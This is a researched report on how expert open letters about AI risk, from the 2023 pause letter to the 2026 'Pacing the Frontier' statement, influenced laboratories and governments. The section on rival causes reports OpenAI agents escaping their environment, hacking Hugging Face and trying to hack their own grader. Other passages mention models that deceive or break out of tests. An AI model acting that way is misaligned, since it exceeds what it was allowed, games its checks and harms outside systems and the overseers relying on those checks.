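The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources and legal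 liability for harm caused by AI.

By 29 March, Fortune (2023) had counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI did, but his company was best known for generating images, so he had less to lose from a pause on models beyond GPT-4.

### Why people signed

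For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of the six-month pause the letter called for. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

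Most of them did not share its fears of catastrophe either. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. They agreed that AI companies were moving too fast and that someone should say so in public.

The signatories hoped to influence different people. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he expected them to make a difference that a thousand signatures would not. Others mainly wanted public attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

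This was a course paper with a small sample. The students deliberately contacted extra signatories from MIT, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who ignore the email. We can't infer from the interviews what the other 30,000 signatories thought, but they do show that a long list of names is weak evidence that experts agree with a particular request.

The interviews also make it harder to judge whether the letter succeeded. It failed as a request for a pause, but many of the signatories interviewed wanted attention, and it got plenty. That is a generous standard, because nearly any famous letter would meet it. The wish for attention may also explain why the pause signatories, unlike the researchers who boycotted KAIST, threatened nothing. Few of them expected the companies to comply.

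### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI came closest, though apparently not because of the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he said he disagreed with how the letter framed the issue. Google announced the same month that it was training a new model, Gemini, and later said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within four months of signing.

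Six months after the letter, Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun". Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, because they were in a "race to the bottom". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, had told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust one another to do so.

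Reiner believed that the companies had slowed somewhat, though he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter. The companies announced nothing that supports this. The letter reached step two on the scale of uptake because Altman responded publicly but development continued.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

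According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories this time included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

A statement that short could attract people who disagreed about almost everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, called it "a tent large enough to include me" in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* He said the sentence sounded true both to people like him and to people who thought the problem was more or less under control.

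The signatories achieved that breadth by not asking anyone to do anything in particular. A chief executive could sign the statement and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it, and for that reason critics such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, called the exercise theatre. The statement has no score for development because a laboratory could neither comply with it nor defy it.

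### How governments responded

Politicians began citing the statements within weeks. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied to the pause letter with their own letter. They called some of its claims alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit. The Senate hearing at which Altman rejected the pause followed in May.

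Britain's response is the easiest to trace:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders discuss AI at their summit in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces a global summit on AI safety |
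| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

Sunak's speech on 26 October contains the best evidence that an expert statement influenced a government. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act", and that he was doing so that day (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The first action he announced was the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body to test new models. He also said he would ask the countries at the summit to create an expert panel, inspired by the climate panel, to publish a report on the state of AI science.

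Quoting a statement in a speech is weaker evidence of its influence than an internal email, because a politician who already has a policy will look for experts who support it. The dates suggest that Sunak's policy was well under way before the extinction statement. Six days earlier, he had met the heads of the three laboratories, and that week Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported the government's change of tone. In its June press release announcing the summit, the British government credited that meeting and the G7 talks with helping to prepare for it. Sunak had also already promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI.

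The three chief executives could therefore have persuaded him in private. The statement probably mattered most because he could quote it to voters as evidence that hundreds of other experts shared the concern. By 12 June he was telling an audience that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks, according to UKTN (2023).

Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament that September and called for a body like the climate panel to advise on the risks and benefits of AI. The statement could not have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models came later, and the twelve legislators' letter suggests that the pause letter encouraged the legislators to some extent. They also had other reasons, since European governments had discussed how to cover general-purpose AI since 2021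 and ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious.

The link is weakest for Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order mentions neither statement. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI had also added to the president's worries about the technology.

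At Bletchley, 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI safety. Governments also backed the panel that Sunak had proposed and chose Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, to lead it. The panel's work became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio went on to advise governments on the science, which is the route to influence that Haas described.

These institutions could not make any company slow down. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and his institute had no power to block a release. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own. On the same scale, governments reached step two, though that understates what they did, since they spent money and built expertise that a regulator could later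 use.

### Attention, and ChatGPT as a rival cause

Six months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stricter European draft law and polls showing public concern.

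Few people noticed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. A similar letter drew a great deal of attention only after millions of readers had tried a chatbot.

The figures on attention are consistent with either cause:

- In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. ChatGPT's growth, the release of GPT-4 and both statements all fell between the two surveys.
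- Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the world's legislative proceedings in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. An annual count cannot separate March from May, and many of the mentions had nothing to do with extinction.
- The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. But the poll came out before the extinction statement, so it measures the opinion that the signatories were joining.

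The experts probably influenced which danger leaders named more than how often they talked about AI. There seems to be no published count of news stories that separates the effect of the letters from that of products such as ChatGPT, which might well have produced all the extra coverage of AI. ChatGPT is a less convincing explanation for what politicians said about AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a school essay will think of cheating and jobs before human extinction, yet Sunak and von der Leyen both used the signatories' exact words.

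The organisers later made more modest claims. In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British summit as a way of slowing AI down. The summit produced no agreement to do so. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Aguirre conceded that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". He welcomed Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act, but did not say that the letter had caused them.

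The signatories were divided as well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was amazed by how strongly the public had responded. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much larger request, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human minds). The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be built "safely and controllably".

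More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total eventually passed 134,000, about four times the number the institute lists for the pause letter.

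Companies did not change course. Meta had set up its Superintelligence Labs division that summer, and two weeks after the statement Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, though it promised to keep the technology under human control. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the pause letter either. The statement's rating for 2025 is step one.

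In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin cited a poll showing that Americans did not want superintelligence. The institute published the poll with the statement, so the poll cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

The comparison with 2023 suggests that who signs a statement matters more than how many people sign it. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted a statement with a few hundred signatories, and Sunak said he was acting because the developers themselves had warned of the risk. But politics had also changed. In 2023 governments were looking for something to say about a startling new technology, while by late 2025 the Trump administration had embraced AI and wanted the United States to lead.

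A prohibition would also be harder to apply than the pause. A company knows at least roughly whether it is training a model more powerful than GPT-4. But nobody has the job of deciding when scientists have reached a consensus or how much public support is enough, and a company could say that its next model falls short of superintelligence.

### The red-lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has the most testable request of the four. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025 during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational and enforceable. A red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

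The call's signatories include Hinton, Bengio, former heads of state, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons or to copy itself without human permission, but do not endorse any particular one. They leave that choice to scientists and diplomats, which makes the call easier to sign but leaves governments to settle the hardest part, where to draw the lines.

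With less than four weeks left, governments are not going to meet the deadline. The organisers' own plan fell short of it from the start:

| Step the organisers hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 | The organisers' account of their progress mentions a workshop there and no endorsement |
| A UN dialogue in Geneva in July produces a document defining red lines | In September the UN human rights chief was still calling for countries to agree on some |
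| By the end of 2026, the General Assembly invites negotiations, or a group of ministers launches them | No such resolution or statement had appeared by early December |

Even if every step had succeeded, negotiations would only just have begun by the date on which the signatories wanted working limits.

The organisers' achievements are smaller. They say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops, where participants kept naming the same dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they list Pope Francis among the leaders who have supported binding limits, but he died five months before the launch.

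In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*) and independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). Türk may have taken the phrase from the campaign, but scientists from China and the West had used it at a meeting in Beijing in 2024, so his wording is weak evidence that the campaign influenced him.

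The main obstacle, disagreement between governments, was clear at the General Assembly later that month. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Trump said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron of France wanted more power to audit AI models but also wanted every region to build its own.

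The campaign's organisers list autonomous weapons as an example of a red line, and in November states gave themselves two more years to discuss that issue alone. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new target from Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December. The target falls almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

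The call has reached step two so far, because officials have adopted its language without agreeing to any limit. Willing countries could still announce negotiations, but unless the United States joined, any agreement would not bind OpenAI, Google or Anthropic there, where they build most of their models.

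## The 2026 frontier AI statements and what followed

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared the same race that the pause letter had tried to interrupt in 2023, but this time many of the signatories were taking part in it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed the pause letter, but he signed this statement. Four months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

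### What the employees asked for

According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the leading AI companies think they may soon automate AI research, and nobody can predict how much faster AI would then improve. Progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need more time. But each company and country has a strong reason not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

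The list grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy that a web user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The statement's own site later listed 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and several co-founders of Anthropic.

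These people were a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz reproduced a count from the first evening by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for company names and took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

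The shares are rough because the Google staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind, and many employees may not have seen the statement by that evening. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. Elon Musk's company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace the advance of AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 were asking for something their employer already supported, whereas the Google employees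 who protested against Project Maven in 2018 were trying to change their employer's mind.

### Why they asked for tools and not a slowdown

The signatories all endorsed preparing for a possible slowdown, but they disagreed on whether to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether anyone would ever need to reduce the pace, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

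They also had a practical reason. An agreement to slow down would work only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that competitors who agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law.

Checking is partly an engineering problem. Mowshowitz linked to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which found that anyone with enough information about how an AI model's internal calculations ran can reproduce them exactly. An inspector might use this to rerun a sample of a company's computing and detect whether the company had lied about what its chips were doing.

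Mowshowitz thought the wording was masterful because "pace" lacked the history of "pause" or "shutdown", and because a reference to existing work on monitoring model releases pitched the request to the White House as an extension of current policy.

The drawback was that the signatories did not name the tools they wanted or say when anyone should use them. A government could fund a few research projects and claim to have done what they asked.

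### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI, which expects superintelligent AI to be lethal by default, went through the text clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected first to the opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. According to Soares, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others above 90. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

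He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" could be read in two ways. The public would think of models that break out of a test and hack another company, which sounds fixable, while some signatories meant that later systems might replace humanity. He thought the proposed remedies, better security and oversight, would be futile once AI had begun to improve itself in earnest. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

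Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but defended the published one, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. They disagree about what a statement is for. A long list of senior names matters most if the statement is meant to show politicians that the people building AI are worried, and Sunak's use of the extinction statement in 2023 supports Mowshowitz. But if it is meant to tell politicians what to do, soft wording lets them agree with the signatories and do something else. The White House did roughly that two months later. Soares was still glad that the statement existed and especially liked its clear request for help.

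### Amodei's first essay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | News breaks that OpenAI's AI agents have hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Early September | Anthropic cites the statement and promises to say more about pacing |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
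| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR evaluators have begun work inside the company |
| 5 November | METR reports on how fast Anthropic's AI is improving |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay and announces the training delay |

The best evidence that the statement influenced a company is a blog post Anthropic published around the beginning of September. According to Fortune (2026), the company noted that senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, and promised to explain within weeks how it would contribute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

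The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a joint framework (New York State Assembly (2026)). Unlike the employees, they addressed the companies directly.

Amodei answered with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Nolan (2026) dates to 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and he linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' site.

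He still thought the 2023 pause would have made little sense. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had dangerous behaviour to study. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

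Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

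*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Anthropic could take only the first step without anyone else's consent, and that step does not slow anything by itself. Amodei argued that it should come first because other companies would not trust a promise to go slowly unless an outsider could check it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had earlier counted companies' safety frameworks. The team has six members, and the company cannot veto its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators can see it and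 tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. In November OpenAI announced that it too would embed outside assessors, including METR.

The first test came on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's help with the research explained much of the increase. The finding became public even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

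Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a description of how AI accelerates research could help others do the same. But without that evidence, readers cannot check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement.

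Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is limited because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR can publish its findings, within limits on confidential information, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic chose to give it access.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

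On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a short accord at the White House. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not only to systems that surpass people.

As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

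- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
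- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington answering a run of safety failures with industry self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

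The accord improves on the 2023 White House commitments in one way, because each signatory promised to let an outsider assess its controls. It shares their weakness that no one is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their word. The government promised better audits, but the employees had asked it to help build a way to slow AI down, and none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI.

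The administration did move to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these moves in a footnote to his second essay, citing a White House fact sheet about a state visit in September (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A hotline could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, whose government might otherwise mistake this for a deliberate attack. It is a small tool of international governance, which is part of what the employees requested. But it does nothing about the pace of AI development, and there is no evidence that the statement prompted it. Overall, the employees' request to the US government has reached step two on the scale of uptake.

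### The pretraining delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how far it acts as people intend. He said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

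Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. He suggested that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far it would set Anthropic back relative to its competitors. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay has a tiny effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

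A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues during it. Suppose the postponed model would have made the researchers 20 per cent faster. In six weeks without it, they would do work that would have taken five weeks with it, so the delay would set them back one week. The setback would be smaller still if their existing models are nearly as useful, or if other kinds of progress matter more than the next pretraining run.

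The waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it, because it would apply again with each new model:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The second row rests on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It used the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Both sets of figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

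Even so, the proposals fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk, since 126 days is about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay he had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after the second he revised that to 85. Lifland was more polite but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

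The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure and align a model before creating it, which is useful even if a dangerous system arrives somewhere only three days later than it otherwise would. A defender of the delay could therefore argue that the arrival date is the wrong measure. But the extra weeks do not help with a rival's model, and Amodei's argument for pacing was about the whole industry.

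Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A newly listed share can jump for many reasons, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

### What else could explain these events

The strongest rival cause is the Hugging Face incident. In July the public learned that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

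News of the hacking broke about a week before the statement came out. The organisers had probably begun earlier, since they had to agree on wording with at least one company and collect more than a thousand names. But the incident must have made people more willing to sign and journalists more willing to listen. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) presented the petition as a sequel to the hacking. Mowshowitz, who had opposed an immediate forced slowdown, wrote that the incident should change people's views.

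Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which was the employees' statement. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The accord's clause on unintended hacking also suggests that the incidents had an influence, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases by then. Without the incidents, Amodei might still have written an essay, but it is hard to imagine the White House meeting taking place.

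The other causes fit some dates better than others:

- Several AI researchers resigned in public that autumn and accused their companies of recklessness. Their departures could have added to the pressure in October and November, but they cannot explain the statement in July.
- The midterm elections in November came after the first essay and the accord. They may have influenced the second essay. Democrats will soon control Congress, and a company that expects a law has a reason to propose one and to show that it already follows it.
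- METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came out 25 days before the delay. It gave Amodei a specific reason to be seen to slow down.
- On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings before their models began hacking outside systems. The report came too late to cause the White House meeting, though it made self-policing look less convincing.

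xAI provides a useful comparison. Its staff were absent from the statement, yet Musk signed the accord with everyone else. The accord therefore seems to have owed little to employees' signatures. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and also made the largest concessions, but a company that attracts worried people would probably have done more than its rivals anyway.

The statement's most likely effect was on language and timing. It gave chief executives a word, "pacing", that they could use without seeming to endorse the 2023 letter. Anthropic then publicly tied its promise of further steps to the statement, which made it awkward for the company not to take any.

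### The letter defending open models

"Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter to Washington, was dated 24 July, four days before the employees' statement. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download and run. The letter seems to have been a defence against any government move to restrict such models on safety grounds.

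The signatories argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because they can be stolen and outsiders cannot see how they fail. They added that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses. They also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, denying that it had ever called for a ban on open-weight models but asking for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

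OpenAI later signed this letter and also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". The two positions are compatible in principle but would be hard to combine. A government could enforce a waiting period before a new model is used for AI research if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, but not once the developer has released the weights and thousands of people have copies.

The open-weights letter also had a much easier task. Its signatories wanted the government not to restrict the publication of weights, while the employees wanted it to build something new with other countries. The government could meet the first request by doing nothing, so the continued freedom to publish weights would not show that the letter had worked.

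### When the signatories run the companies

In most of the earlier cases, experts had to persuade someone else to act. Amodei signed the statement and also deploys AI, so he could carry out part of his own advice as soon as he decided to. The first commitment came less than seven weeks after the statement, but nobody can hold him to it. Anthropic had already dropped one promise to pause, in February 2026, and it calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

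The employees below him gave up some of their leverage by signing alongside their bosses. The researchers who boycotted KAIST threatened to withhold their help, and the Google staff who opposed Maven could leave. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made no threat, and they were asking a government that does not depend on their labour. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, and doubted that this one would move a US government so reluctant to share control with other countries.

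Mowshowitz warned that employees of AI companies will probably lose their leverage, and urged them to organise while they still had it. If the signatories are right that AI will soon do most AI research, their employers will need them less as the danger they describe grows.

Outsiders also have reason to ask who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf accepted that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei wrote that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf concluded that such decisions should not be left to Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raised the related problem that Amodei hopes to pull rivals towards safer practice by leading the industry, but admits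 that leading also speeds the industry up.

Self-interest does not explain everything Amodei did. In November he delayed his own product without waiting for competitors and asked for legislation that would let the government block the training of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Both actions are harder to dismiss as advertising than a general warning would be.

Executives' signatures also change how a government can respond. When independent scientists warn about a product, a politician who wants to respond has to demand something of the companies. In September the executives giving the warning were at a White House meeting, and Trump could respond by inviting them to regulate themselves.

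## Laws, liability and insurance that could give frontier warnings force

Some rules for frontier AI carry penalties, unlike the White House accord, and a few let outside experts influence who has to pay them.

### Frameworks and audits in three states

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these are companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 they have had to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 53*, the framework must describe, among other things, how the company "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

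A developer therefore has to explain what it does about outside standards, but it does not have to adopt any. It need not respond to a warning that no standards body has taken up and that has not become industry consensus.

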